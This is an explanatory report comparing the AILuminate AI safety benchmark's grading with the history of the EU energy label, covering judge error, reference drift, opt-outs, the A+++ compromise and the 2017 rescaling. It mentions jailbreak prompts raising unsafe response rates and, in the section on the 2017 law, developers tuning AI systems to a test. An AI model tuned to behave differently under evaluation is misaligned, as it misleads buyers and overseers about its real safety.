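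The grades for single hazard categories are much less certain, because each relies on only 1,000 prompts. A system gets an Excellent in a category if it gives no more than one unsafe response. A system whose true rate of unsafe responses is 0.3%, three times the limit, would get an Excellent about one time in five.

The reference is an estimate too, and its error carries over into S*. In the example above, the model had 96 unsafe responses and the later reference had 60. If the two results are independent, the 95% interval for S* runs from about 1.2 to 2.2, so the model could easily have been graded Good instead of Fair.

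More prompts would reduce this kind of error, but not the errors made by the automated judges, which Ghosh and colleagues consider the largest source of error they have observed. They calculated how far each system's score could move if the judges were wrong as often as checks against human labels suggested. The range can span several grades and is widest for the worst-performing systems.

MLCommons tuned the judges to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so they wrongly flag many safe ones. In 2026, Maple and colleagues found the same tendency in the judges for the jailbreak test.

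Ghosh and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because the same judges assess the reference system, so the bias largely cancels out of S*. The bias would cancel if the judges inflated every violation rate by the same proportion. But false alarms occur on safe responses, so they add roughly the same number of percentage points to every system that is mostly safe.

Suppose the judges wrongly flag 0.5% of safe responses. This hardly matters when the reference is near 20%. But if the reference models improved to a true rate of 0.2%, they would score about 0.7%, and a perfectly safe system would score 0.5%. Its S* would be about 0.7, so it would get a Good. It could never get an Excellent, because about 60 of its responses would be wrongly flagged, five times the limit.

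With judges like these, the measured reference could never fall below 0.5%, and nearly all safe systems would get a Good, so the scale would not collapse into Excellent and Poor. The top grade is reachable only if the judges' false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, so if systems keep improving, MLCommons will need better judges before it needs new grade boundaries.

### Versions and results up to late 2026

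An earlier version, 0.5, came out in 2024 as a trial. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the benchmark's developers found problems that could have given people a false sense of safety. They kept a list of these problems and possible fixes, and more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on version 1.0, which introduced the five grades from Poor to Excellent. MLCommons announced version 1.1, which added French, at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025).

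By October 2026 the test had reached version 1.4, which Maple and colleagues used as the baseline for their jailbreak test. Buyers looking for grades will mostly find older material. In June 2026 MLCommons's general description of the test still covered version 1.0, with the same five grades. Its results pages also kept the original definition of the reference, the two best open models under 15 billion parameters.

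The table counts the overall grades in each set of results.

| Results | Retrieved | Excellent | Very Good | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (US), v1.0 | 4 September 2025 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| French, v1.0 | 9 January 2026 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese, v0.5 demo | 1 May 2026 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The English grades come from MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. The four systems graded Very Good were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9b and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE. GPT-4o got a Good. The only Poor went to OLMo, an older model that MLCommons included to show how difficult the test is. Of the 33 grades in the table, 20 are Good. A cluster in the middle is to be expected, because the reference is taken from the best small models and Good covers violation rates from half to one and a half times the reference's.

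No system is graded Excellent, but this is weak evidence about current systems because the English list consists of models from 2024, which their developers have since replaced several times. Some of today's systems might qualify, provided the judges don't wrongly flag too many of their safe responses.

More recently, Maple and colleagues gave eight open models 264 prompts without any jailbreak, and 11.08% of the responses were unsafe. With jailbreaks, the figure rose to 18.65%. The researchers chose the prompts partly by how several systems had responded to them, so 11.08% isn't comparable with an official AILuminate score. Still, it is more than 50 times the 0.2% at which the Very Good grade would disappear, which suggests that this is not close to happening.

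The lists also omit grades for some well-known systems. The French results page, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, lists three systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA as opt-outs, because their providers forbid such testing or asked MLCommons to omit the results. The Chinese page, also titled *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, lists the same three opt-outs and shows the graded systems without their names. Neither page gives the providers' reasons. If developers tend to withdraw systems they expect to do badly, the published grades will make the market as a whole look better than it is.

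### What a published grade must include

MLCommons controls how companies may advertise their grades. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who states an overall grade to name the system, the language, the test's full title and version number, and the date they retrieved the result. Companies may publish only official results, not those from the practice test, and may compare grades only within the same version and language.

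The results support the language rule. Gemma 2 9b got a Very Good in English and a Good in French, while Mistral Large with its content filter got a Good in English and a Very Good in French. Neither model is necessarily safer in one language than in the other, because each language has its own prompts and the references can also diverge. The English and Chinese reports, for example, have very different grade boundaries.

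A grade also depends on the system's exact set-up. Without the filter, Mistral Large got only a Fair in English. MLCommons therefore treats a system as a different one after any change that affects its responses, and a company may not advertise a grade for a version that MLCommons hasn't tested. Ghosh and colleagues list possible penalties up to a permanent ban from the benchmark.

When MLCommons retires a version of the test, developers who cite results from it must also state that those results are "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making". This solves part of the problem in the worked example, because the model's Very Good and its later Fair would carry different version numbers, and the company couldn't keep advertising the Very Good as current.

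A buyer who saw a Very Good under one version and a Fair under the next might still conclude that the model had become less safe, because the rules don't require a company to print the violation rate or the reference. Printing "0.8%, against a reference of 2%" and then "0.8%, against a reference of 0.5%" would show that the grade fell because the reference became stricter, as long as the prompts and the judges had stayed the same.

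The retrieval date can mislead too, since it records when someone looked up the grade, not when MLCommons ran the test. A company could look up a 2024 result in December 2026 and correctly list the later date. The version number is a better guide to a grade's age, but only for readers who know when each version came out, and MLCommons doesn't always label versions consistently. It announced its French test as part of version 1.1, but the French results page is headed version 1.0 and describes the test as being in English.

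## Why did the EU energy label end up with A+++?

The EU energy label got its A+++ because lawmakers twice added grades above A instead of making the existing grades stricter. Manufacturers didn't want their A appliances to become Bs, while consumer and environmental groups wanted A to remain the top grade. A compromise in 2010 allowed up to three plus grades, and separate efficiency standards then took appliances with the lower grades off the market. After 2014, the lowest grade on a new refrigerator was A+, which was printed in green.

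### The first plus grades

*Commission Directive 94/2/EC* (1994) created the label for refrigerators and freezers, and shops had to display it from 1995. It had seven grades, from a green A to a red G. The grades were absolute, so appliances moved up the scale as they became more efficient.

The European Commission (2003) reported that new refrigerators and freezers had become over 30% more efficient between 1996 and 2000, and credited the label and early minimum standards. About 20% of those sold in 2000 were rated A, and in some markets more than half were. In July 2003 the Commission added A+ and A++ for these appliances as an "interim" arrangement. This let manufacturers show that a refrigerator was unusually efficient without downgrading existing A models to B. But the Commission had put off deciding what to do when many models reached the new grades too, and other appliances kept the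 old scale.

The table shows how crowding developed. The 2005 figure for refrigerators comes from a European Commission memorandum, and the washing-machine and dishwasher figures come from Dimireva's *Energy Labelling Directive* (2010). The 2010 figures cover ten Western European countries and come from Arditi, Meli and Toulouse's *Revising EU energy label*, a 2013 paper by a manufacturers' representative and two environmental campaigners.

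| Appliance | Year | Share in the top grades |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerators and freezers | 2000 | About 20% A |
| Refrigerators and freezers | 2005 | 80% A or better |
| Refrigerators and freezers | 2010 | Over 95% A or better, including nearly 50% A+ or A++ |
| Washing machines and dishwashers | 1998 | 10% A |
| Washing machines and dishwashers | 2005 | About 90% A |

With the plus grades, people buying refrigerators could still tell the better half of the market from the rest, while people buying washing machines had no such help. But a plain A no longer meant that a refrigerator was better than most. In 2010 nearly half of refrigerators and freezers were better than an A, and fewer than 5% were worse. The Commission expected efficiency gains to slow from 2015 if it left the grades unchanged.

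### Who wanted what

CECED, the European association of appliance manufacturers, proposed in December 2007 to replace the letters with numbers. ANEC's *Revision of the EU Energy Label layout* (2008) describes a scale that would start with grades from 1, the least efficient, to 7, the most efficient. When better models arrived, the scale would gain an 8 and lose the 1. A refrigerator with a 7 would keep it, but the colour beside the number would shift from dark green towards yellow. The number would have been an absolute grade, while the colour would have roughly shown how the product compared with newer ones.

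ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, thought this would confuse people. Buyers wouldn't know what the highest number was, and many would assume 1 was the best. A washing machine with a green 7 might stand near a television with a yellow 9. ANEC wanted to keep A to G and print the year next to the letter. Every grade would shift down once 40% of appliances had an A, and in any case every five years. ANEC didn't expect buyers to feel cheated, because they already knew from mobile phones that the best product one year may not be the best the next.

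The label helped manufacturers recover what they had spent on developing better appliances, as the European Commission (2008) acknowledged, and a downgrade could end that benefit early. CECED warned in February 2009 that moving existing appliances down one grade could cost the industry €1.5 billion and put thousands of jobs at risk. Environmental groups quoted this warning in *What Energy Label for Europe?* (2009), their submission to a European Parliament hearing, and challenged opponents of the A-to-G scale to provide evidence. Some manufacturers would probably have lost sales, but people still replace broken refrigerators, so much of that business would have gone to competitors.

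British and French retail associations joined consumer and environmental groups in supporting a closed A-to-G scale. *When is an A not an A?*, signed by ANEC, BEUC, BRC, EEB, FCD and WWF, argued that only regular rescaling would keep the simple advice "Buy A" true. The retailers supported this even though their staff would have had to explain why last month's A was now a B.

The Commission proposed adding percentages to the A grade. An "A-20%" appliance would be 20% more efficient than an A, and for refrigerators A-20% and A-40% would replace A+ and A++. A committee of experts approved the proposal on 31 March 2009, according to IIR's *European Union*.

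On 5 May 2009 the European Parliament voted by 566 to 28 for a closed scale, with each version valid for three to five years, according to its *Energy-related products* (2009). The next day, 399 members voted against the percentage label for televisions, enough to block it. Only 389 opposed the one for refrigerators, four short of the majority needed, according to a Green press release in bartstaes.be's *Commissie is teruggefloten over energielabels*.

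The Commission then postponed votes on minimum energy standards for boilers, water heaters and air conditioners until the institutions agreed on a label. The environmental groups estimated that effective standards could cut these products' emissions by more than a quarter, so both sides had a reason to settle.

That autumn Sweden, which was chairing the talks for the member states, backed a scale up to A++++. Industry and some governments still refused to accept any downgrade, as EurActiv's *EU agrees on new energy-efficiency labels* (2009) reported. On 17 November the negotiators settled on A+++ as the highest grade allowed.

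### A compromise that neither side liked

Parliament gave its final approval in May 2010. The directive limited the label to seven grades, so a label that began at A+++ had to end at D. The colours shifted so that the top grade was still dark green. New labels for refrigerators, washing machines and dishwashers ran from A+++ to D, while the television label initially ran from A to G.

The negotiators left open when the grades would next become stricter. The directive called for a review when "a significant proportion" of products reached the top two grades and distinguishing further between products could save more energy. Greens/EFA's *Energy efficiency labelling* had described the deal as limiting those two grades to a third of products, but the review clause gave no figure. The Commission had to reconsider the label's layout by the end of 2014 but didn't have to rescale the grades. Under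 Parliament's earlier proposal, every set of grades would have expired within five years.

Manufacturers had avoided a downgrade and could now compete for higher grades. But the directive allowed nothing above A+++, so the same argument would return once many products reached that grade. Arditi and colleagues write that the industry still lacked the long-term plan it wanted for its investments.

Environmental and consumer groups had stopped A++++, but they had failed to keep the simple message that A was best. They also doubted that buyers would see as much difference between A+++ and A++ as between A and B. The Green politician Satu Hassi compared the new scale to replacing Olympic medals with "gold+, gold++ and gold+++".

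The two sides also disagreed about whether plus grades worked. Manufacturers pointed out that A+ and A++ refrigerators had reached nearly half the market within seven years. Consumer groups replied that these grades had little influence on buyers. The sales figures can't settle this because they don't show whether buyers were looking for the plus grades or choosing from what shops stocked.

From late 2011, television manufacturers had to use at least the A-to-G scale, but could choose one that started at A+, A++ or A+++. One shop could therefore display four different scales, and an A could be the top grade on one television and the fourth-highest on another.

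### How minimum standards emptied the bottom

While the label encouraged people to buy better appliances, a separate set of EU rules banned the worst ones. According to IIR's summary of the 2009 plan, refrigerators graded B or below would leave the market in July 2010 and those graded A in 2012, and the rules would tighten again in 2014. *Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences* (Faure, Guetlein and Schleich, 2021) states that all sales below A+ ended in 2014.

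A+ was the lowest grade still on sale, but the label also showed A, B, C and D below it. Because A+ was green and third of seven positions, a buyer could reasonably think it was well above average. When the EU decided to drop the plus grades in 2017, the consumer organisation BEUC wrote in *The EU adopts simpler Energy label on consumer goods* that fewer than one in four consumers understood that A+ was the lowest grade on sale.

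The green on the label was accurate in absolute terms, since an A+ refrigerator was more efficient than one rated A, the best grade available until 2003. The color misled people only about how the refrigerator compared with others they could buy.

The law now required every new refrigerator to be in the top three grades, so models were certain to crowd there. This also makes it hard to judge how well the plus grades worked. Faure and colleagues cite research on eight EU countries between 2007 and 2017, which found that the new label and the stricter standards together raised the market share of appliances graded A+ or better by about 15 to 38 percentage points. Some of that increase must have come from the ban on lower grades, but the estimate doesn't separate the ban's effect from the label's.

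### What buyers made of the new scale

The main study of how people understood the new label came from CLASP, a nonprofit that promotes efficient appliances, and the consultancy Navigant. *The new energy label*, by Waide, Watson and colleagues, reports that the researchers worked in ten European cities in November and December 2011, just as the labels were coming into use. They held ten focus groups with a total of 95 people and interviewed 30 more individually in London, Prague and Paris.

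Participants filled in questionnaires and looked at cards showing labels for different appliances. They ranked products by efficiency, first alone and then after a group discussion. They also named the lowest grade they would accept and how much more they would pay for a better one. Refrigerators had the A+++ to D scale and televisions had A to G, so the researchers could compare reactions to the two scales.

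People understood both scales about equally well. In a simple test with three products, 77% picked out both the most and the least efficient. With four products and less obvious energy figures, 55% ranked all the refrigerators correctly and 47% all the televisions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Mixing an A+-to-F television label with A-to-G ones also caused no clear difficulty.

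The scales differed more in how strongly they motivated people. The table shows the lowest grade participants said they would accept.

| Position on the label | Television | Refrigerator |
|---|---|---|
| Top | A: 45% | A+++: 15% |
| Second | B: 25% | A++: 28% |
| Third | C: 21% | A+: 39% |

Participants most often named the top grade as the lowest they would accept for a television, but only the third grade for a refrigerator. In the full report, *The New European Energy Label*, Waide and Watson (2013) conclude from this that A+++ was less motivating than A and had weakened the label's effect on the market. They describe the gap as two grades, but it is only one by the median answers, which were B for televisions (the second grade) and A+ for refrigerators (the third).

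Participants' comments help explain the result. Many thought an A was already good and that the plus signs marked small differences within it. Some mixed up ++ and +++, and some found the plus signs patronising. Most said they would buy only from the green part of the scale. For refrigerators, the lowest green grade was A+, which would soon be the legal minimum, so buying only green would no longer exclude any new model.

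The evidence on price is weaker. On average, participants said they would pay 44% more for the best refrigerator and 50% more for the best television than for a mid-range appliance costing €300. The answers varied widely, so this gap of six percentage points is only about one standard error, assuming the two sets of answers are independent samples.

The study also had a basic limitation in that it compared different products and never showed anyone a refrigerator label with a redrawn A-to-G scale. People may think differently about refrigerators and televisions. However, participants often said that efficiency mattered more for refrigerators, which run all day, so this difference should have shifted the results in the opposite direction. The study gives good reason to suspect that plus grades weaken motivation, but Waide and Watson go too far in calling their findings "definitive".

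Its best-known figure has also changed as others have repeated it. In *European Union Re-scales Energy Label*, CLASP writes that an average of 30% of the people interviewed disliked the new scale and grades. Waide and colleagues' paper says that an average of 30% of the groups, or about three groups out of ten, didn't understand them. The plus signs were the next most common complaint, at 25%.

### How the findings reached policy

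Waide and Watson recommended that the Commission's upcoming evaluation test whether plus grades were less motivating. If they were, Waide and Watson wanted the EU to consider regularly redrawing the A-to-G scale. CLASP brought manufacturers, governments and campaigners together to discuss how to do this, and credits the study with helping to "shift momentum" towards rescaling.

CLASP is describing the influence of its own work, but the official documents are consistent with its account. The 2014 evaluation concluded that the scale had reached its limits, according to a timeline by the campaign network INFORSE-Europe. In its impact assessment, the European Commission (2015) then argued for changing the scale because most products were in the top grades and the plus grades had proved less effective than A to G at persuading people to buy efficient products. In July 2015 it proposed a return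 to A to G, which became law in 2017.

Research alone probably wasn't enough. Opponents of A++++ had already cited a University of St Gallen survey with a similar finding in 2009, and the negotiators added plus grades anyway. By 2015, no more plus grades could be added. CECED's director, Paolo Falcioni, told the trade journalist Corti that existing products would have to move down because nothing could go above A+++. The limit of three plus grades, a minor concession in 2009, had left the industry to choose between rescaling and a crowded label.

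### How added grades hide differences

Adding a grade at the top lets existing products keep their grades. A refrigerator that earned an A in 1999 could still have an A in 2010, even though nearly half the market was more efficient by then. But as products improve and standards remove the worst, the products on sale fall into fewer of the label's grades. After 2014, the best and worst new refrigerators were only two grades apart, and the label showed both grades in green.

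The later A-to-G scale shows roughly how much difference this hid. For their experiment, Faure and colleagues used Commission information to match A+++ to B, A++ to E and A+ to G. Refrigerators rated A+++ and A+ were two grades apart on the old scale and became five apart on the new one, and the colors for the three grades went from all green to a range that ended in red. The match is approximate because the new label also uses a different efficiency calculation.

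The same thing could happen to the ten invented AI systems if their label gained an A+ and an A++. If a regulator then banned systems with violation rates above 1%, Systems 9 and 10 would disappear, and System 8's plain A would be the worst grade available.

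## How did the EU return to A–G, and has the new scale lasted?

The EU returned to A–G through a 2017 law that abolished the plus grades and required the European Commission to set stricter criteria for each letter. The first new labels reached shops in March 2021. Under the law, each new scale was meant to stay useful for about ten years, and the scales for refrigerators, dishwashers and lamps seem roughly on course. The washing machine scale failed quickly, with 90% of registered models in A again by about 2025. Making the grades stricter has so far taken the Commission at least four years each time.

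### What the 2017 law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369 setting a framework for energy labelling* (2017) defines the label as a closed scale of seven letters in seven colours, from a dark green A to a red G. Nobody can add a grade above A, so when products improve beyond what the scale can distinguish, the main remedy is rescaling.

A closed scale needs to start with room for products to improve before they fill the top grade. It also needs a rule for rescaling.

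| Situation | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| A new or rescaled label | No product expected in A at launch, and no majority of models in A for at least ten years |
| A technology likely to improve faster | No product expected in A or B at launch |
| 30% of units sold are in A, or 50% are in A and B | A review, if further technological progress can be expected |
| Neither share reached within eight years | The Commission must identify what has held the label back |

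The first two rules depend on a forecast. Before the label appears in shops, the Commission has to estimate how efficient products will be a decade later and set the threshold for A accordingly.

Unlike the 2010 directive, the law sets figures for when a review is due. Once the share of sales reaches 30%, the Commission has up to three years to finish a study and present it to a forum of governments, companies, and consumer and environmental groups. It may then rescale the label, but the law doesn't require it to. It can't rescale a label a second time unless sales have reached one of the two shares.

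The condition about further progress rules out rescaling for products that have almost stopped improving. If nearly every washing machine were as efficient as physics and cost allowed, a crowded A class would be accurate, and stricter boundaries would exaggerate small differences in electricity bills.

The law is also meant to correct a problem at the bottom of the scale, where the old refrigerator label kept showing grades after products in them were banned. If minimum standards ban products graded E, F or G, the label must show those grades in grey.

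Two other provisions deal with grades that don't match the product. Suppliers may not sell a product designed to behave differently under test to get a better result. If a software update would make an appliance perform worse than stated on its label, the supplier must ask for the owner's consent and explain any change of grade. Both problems also arise with AI systems, which developers can tune to a test and update after a buyer has chosen them.

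Governments that subsidise efficient products must target the two highest grades that contain a significant number of products, or higher grades. If a rescaling leaves A empty, they can therefore still subsidise products in B and C. But when 90% of models are in A, a subsidy for the top two grades excludes almost no models.

### One empty grade or two

The Commission opened the negotiations in July 2015. According to the European Parliament's *Review of the Energy Efficiency Labelling Directive 2010/30/EU*, the Commission proposed an automatic mechanism for future rescaling and wanted to leave the top two grades empty at launch. In November the national governments, meeting in the Council, agreed to leave only A empty. They argued that this would encourage progress, keep the rules stable and limit how often the scale had to change.

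Those arguments apply even more strongly to leaving two grades empty. But the best product on sale then starts with a C, which is hard to advertise, and only five grades remain to separate the products.

Members of the European Parliament wanted an earlier review, once 25% of products sold were rated A. They agreed with the 50% figure for A and B together. They also wanted every existing label rescaled within five years.

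In March 2017, the negotiators agreed to set the threshold for A at 30% and to give different products different deadlines. According to Parliament's summary, the deal empties the top two grades, but the published law requires that only for fast-moving technologies. Parliament approved the text in June by 535 votes to 46. MEPs had also asked for compensation for people whose appliances were less efficient than labelled, but the negotiators left this for future reviews.

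The ten invented AI systems illustrate the effect of a second empty grade. The best system had a violation rate of 0.8% in year 1. If the label's owner had set the limit for an A at 0.5% that year, the grade would have been empty at first, but it would have held one system in year 2 and five in year 3.

Suppose the owner had left two grades empty, with limits of 0.1% for an A and 0.5% for a B. In year 3, two systems would have had an A and three a B, so buyers could have told the best two from the next three. But if all ten systems sold equally well, half the market would have been in the top two grades, and the EU's rule would have called for a review by year 3 with or without the second empty grade. A second empty grade therefore separates the best systems for longer, but doesn't necessarily extend the life of the scale.

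### The switch in March 2021

The law gave priority to six labels, for washing machines, washer-dryers, dishwashers, refrigerators, lamps and televisions. The Commission had to adopt their new grades by November 2018. The deadline was August 2023 for most other products and 2030 for boilers, water heaters and most central heating.

The heating labels came last partly because the technology was changing slowly. Their plus grades also served a clear purpose, separating heaters that used renewable energy (A+ or better) from those that burned fossil fuels (A at best).

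According to the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026), the first group was completed in March 2019, a few months late. Shops and websites switched to the new labels on 1 March 2021, and lamp labels followed on 1 September.

The law set out the switch in steps:

- Four months before the date, suppliers had to start providing both labels with each product, usually in the box.
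- Until the date, retailers had to keep displaying the old label and could not show the new one.
- From the date, retailers had 14 working days to replace the label on every product on display, in shops and online.

Retailers had to ask the supplier for a new label for stock delivered before the four months began, and the supplier had to send it within five working days. There were exceptions for leftover stock. For example, if the supplier had gone out of business, shops could sell the remaining units under the old label for another nine months.

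These rules kept the transition short for people comparing products in a shop, but buyers could still be confused at home when they opened the box and found two labels with different letters for the same machine.

Buyers could not use a simple table to convert old grades into new ones, because the tests and calculations often changed along with the grade boundaries. According to the European Commission, a product rated A+++ on the old scale might become a B or a C on the new one.

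A drop from A+++ to C could therefore reflect a stricter boundary, a different measurement or both. Two machines that had both been rated A+++ could also receive different new grades, and a buyer couldn't tell from the label alone whether the old scale had hidden a real difference or the new test had created one.

### Washing machines filled A again

The law required the Commission to report by August 2025 on how the new labels were working. The Commission decided to publish the report together with a proposal to simplify the rules, and both appeared on 24 June 2026.

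In the report's most striking figure, 90% of the washing machine models in the EU's product database had reached A within six years of the 2019 revision. Shoppers had seen the new label for only about four of those years. The law was meant to keep most models out of A until at least ten years after the label's introduction, which for washing machines means 2031.

The report doesn't explain why this happened so fast. Manufacturers may have had more room to improve than the Commission had forecast. They also had two years between the 2019 revision and the switch in shops to design machines for the new A. Some may have designed closely around the conditions of the standard test, which is legal as long as the machine doesn't change its behaviour when tested. Suppliers also declare most grades themselves, so some of the As may be wrong.

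If the improvement is real, even a buyer who picks a washing machine at random now gets an efficient one. Buyers comparing A-rated machines have to use the energy consumption figure, which is below the letters on most labels.

Televisions, monitors and other electronic displays, by contrast, improved more slowly than the Commission expected, and 25% of models are in G, the lowest grade. The Commission suggests that a preference for large screens and high resolution is part of the reason, and is now evaluating the rules for displays.

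The European Commission says the grades for lamps, refrigerators and dishwashers are distributed largely as the law intended, but it gives no percentages. It says the same of televisions, which is hard to reconcile with its account of displays, which include televisions. Televisions may be doing better than monitors and advertising screens, or the Commission may mean only that few televisions have reached A.

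The Commission revised the washing-machine and display labels in the same year and under the same law, but it evidently expected too little improvement from washing machines and too much from displays. A second empty grade would have left washing machines more room at the top, but it would have pushed displays even further down the scale. To set the boundaries well, regulators need to know in advance which products will improve quickly.

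### A trigger without sales figures

The 90% figure doesn't by itself show that washing machines have met the condition for a review. The legal condition is based on units sold, while the 90% is a share of registered models, so a best-selling machine counts the same as one that hardly anyone buys.

The product database can't supply the missing number because the law doesn't require suppliers to report sales figures. They must register every model, with its grade and technical details, before they sell it. The European Commission acknowledges that it usually needs other information to estimate market shares and decide whether a review is due. This gap is odd because one of the database's official purposes is to help the Commission review labels. The negotiators may have left sales figures out because they are commercially sensitive.

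For washing machines today, the gap probably makes no difference, because sales have almost certainly passed the threshold. If 90% of models are in A but account for less than 30% of sales, the other 10% must account for more than 70%. The average machine below A would then have to outsell the average A machine by more than 21 to 1, which is very unlikely.

The gap matters much more earlier, when the review ought to begin. Suppose 40% of models are in A. A machines would still make up less than 30% of sales if the average lower-grade machine sold about 1.6 times as many units as the average A machine. That could easily happen if the efficient models were more expensive. The Commission would then need real sales data to know whether to start the review.

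The report cites one market analysis, which found that the market share of the best washing machines rose by 50% in 2024. Without the starting share, we can't tell whether the new share is above the threshold. A 50% rise could mean going from 10% to 15%, which is below the threshold, or from 60% to 90%, which is far above it.

The database is also an imperfect measure of the current market because its public entries are permanent, even for models no longer sold. Suppliers have to mark those models, but a count of all entries mixes old products with current ones. If the older washing machines were less efficient, the share of A among machines now on sale would be higher than 90%.

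Counting models would be easier than counting units sold, but it would be a worse rule. A manufacturer could shift the percentage by registering several near-identical machines, and a grade could contain many models that few people buy. Units sold are closer to what buyers encounter. It would be better to collect the sales figures, perhaps confidentially, since the database already has a section that only the Commission and national inspectors can see. An AI label with a similar trigger would need figures on how much people use each system, because a count of systems would give an obscure chatbot the same weight as one with a billion users.

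### Revisions take longer than the scale lasts

The Commission has been slow to finish even the first round of rescaling. By June 2026 it had revised six of 15 labels and introduced two new ones, one for smartphones and tablets and one for the refrigerated cabinets that shops sell from. Five labels due by August 2023, including those for ovens and air conditioners, were still in preparation nearly three years later.

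The label for heating systems also still has plus grades, so the best grade is A+++ for a heater but A for a refrigerator. The 2017 law was meant to end this kind of mismatch, because a shopper who has seen an A+++ on one product may wrongly assume that an A on another isn't the best available.

The labels revised in 2019 took four to five years from the start of the review to publication. The European Commission has to study the market, develop a test that laboratories can reproduce, consult the forum and assess the likely effects. It then publishes a draft for comment, notifies the World Trade Organization and consults national experts. Parliament and the Council can still object at the end. The Commission says later revisions have tended to be slower because of court cases, the pandemic, the 2022 energy crisis, work on the database and negotiations over the rules on minimum standards.

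A rough calculation shows why this pace is a problem. Suppose the share of washing machine models in A had risen steadily from zero to 90% over six years, and sales had followed the same path. The share would have reached 30% after two years. If the Commission had noticed at once and completed a revision in four years, the new grades would have been ready when 90% of machines were already in A. Shops would then have needed more time to switch.

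Parliament's 25% threshold would have started the review only four months earlier, and 85% of machines would still have been in A by the time the new grades were ready. Halving the revision time to two years would have reduced that share to 60%. Real progress is rarely this steady, but the comparison suggests that the negotiators' dispute over five percentage points mattered less than the length of the procedure.

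If a revision of the washing-machine label began in mid-2026 and took as long as the previous one, the new grades would be ready in 2030 or 2031. By then, the current A class would have been crowded for at least five years.

The Commission has even less power to rescale the EU's separate tyre label, because the grade boundaries are part of the law and only Parliament and the Council can change them. The label grades tyres on fuel efficiency, noise and wet grip, a safety grade for how well they hold the road in rain. The impact assessment published with the Commission's 2026 proposal found that 87% of car tyres were in the top three grades for wet grip and all were in the top two for noise.

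### The 2026 proposal

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2017/1369 and Regulation (EU) 2020/740* (2026) would make future switches easier for companies. As of June 2026, Parliament and the Council had yet to adopt this omnibus bill, which would amend several laws at once.

During the four months before a switch, suppliers would be able to provide the old label, the new one or both. From the switch date, every product they delivered would need the new label. Retailers would no longer have 14 working days to change their displays. Instead, they would have 12 months to sell stock that had arrived with only the old label.

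If the Commission rescaled washing machines under these rules and a model's A became a C, one shop could display a machine from an earlier delivery with an A while another sold the identical machine with a C. A more efficient machine with a new B could also stand next to an older one that still had its A.

The Commission accepts that this could mislead people. It writes in its impact assessment that shoppers who don't understand the change would be steered towards the old labels and "might be buying less efficient products". It still prefers this to the current rules, which cause a shorter period of confusion but impose complicated duties on companies. Australia already lets shops sell old stock under old labels, and the Commission concludes that the confusion there must be limited. This is weak support, because the assessment cites no study of Australian shoppers.

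The savings it calculates are small. Suppliers would save about €2 million a year in printing costs for each product group that switches, and retailers about €3 million in staff time per switch. The retail figure assumes that shops display one label for every 20 units sold and take five minutes to change it. An average product group sells 24.7 million units a year, so the two savings total about 20 cents per appliance. Retailers might gain more by not having to relabel or discard unsold stock, but the Commission couldn't estimate how much stock they throw away.

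The people it consulted disagreed about how long old labels should remain. Denmark suggested 12 months, Germany and the Netherlands wanted to keep the nine-month limit, and Italy wanted no limit. Germany also wanted to give retailers a month, instead of 14 working days, to change their displays. Consumer organisations opposed showing shoppers two different labels for the same model.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the European Commission's impact assessments, examined a draft in May 2026. The Commission says the Board gave a "non-qualified opinion" and recommended a better analysis of non-compliance, a clearer comparison of the policy options and a fuller assessment of the effects on consumers. The Commission then added a discussion of social effects for each measure. But both options it compared included the same 12-month rule, so the assessment did not compare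 12 months with nine as separate options.

The proposal would also let the Commission update all the grades on the tyre label, which could relieve the crowding. For other products, it would drop the requirement to show banned lower grades in grey, because this has proved hard to apply. If minimum standards later ruled out F and G, the label would still show those grades in colour, and an E product could look better than it was, much as A+ refrigerators did after 2014.

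The proposal would keep the 30% and 50% thresholds, and suppliers would still not have to report sales. The Commission says any further changes to the labelling laws are outside the proposal's scope.

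## Do buyers choose differently after a label is rescaled?

Rescaling changes what people choose, but the effect looks smaller in shops than in surveys. When researchers surveyed Germans using an A-to-G refrigerator label instead of the A+++ one, the predicted share of the best models rose from 37% to 53%. That gain vanished when people saw the old and new labels together. After the real switch in 2021, buyers moved away from the worst grades. The best estimate is that the new label itself cut the electricity used by the average refrigerator sold by 0.7% to 2.2%. Telling people what a product will cost to run may work better than either scale.

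### How a choice experiment puts a price on a grade

In a discrete choice experiment, researchers show people imaginary products and ask which they would buy. One question might offer a B-rated refrigerator for €700 with a two-year warranty and a G-rated one for €350 with a four-year warranty. They vary the price, grade and other features from question to question to work out how much each affects the choice.

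The standard model gives each product a value, V, by adding up the weights of its features. The chance that someone picks product 1 over product 2 is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(V₂ − V₁))

If two products have equal values, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. Willingness to pay for a better grade is the weight of that grade divided by the weight of one euro. In the German refrigerator survey, for example, an A+++ added 1.58 to a product's value compared with an A+, and each extra euro subtracted about 0.00478. Dividing the first number by the second gives €331, the price difference at which the average participant would be equally happy with either product.

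Researchers can use this method to test a label before it exists and to randomly assign people to different labels. But nobody has to pay for the refrigerator they pick, so people tend to overstate what they would spend. The difference in stated spending between two groups is therefore more reliable than the amount stated by either group.

### Plus grades on televisions

The first of these experiments on the EU label tested the opposite change, from A–G to plus grades. Heinzle and Wüstenhagen (2012), in *Dynamic Adjustment of Eco‐labeling Schemes and Consumer Choice*, analysed 2,244 choices by German consumers and found that adding A+, A++ and so on made energy efficiency less important to them. The choices were between televisions, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Disimproving the European Energy Label's value for consumers?* (2010). Half the participants saw the existing label,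 and the other half saw the new grades in an otherwise identical survey.

The study was smaller than the number of choices suggests, because its two groups had only 90 and 97 people, who each made 12 choices. The plus grades were also new to television buyers at the time, as Faure and colleagues point out, so some of the effect may have come from unfamiliarity and could have worn off. The St Gallen survey that opponents of A++++ cited in 2009 was probably an early release of the same research, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

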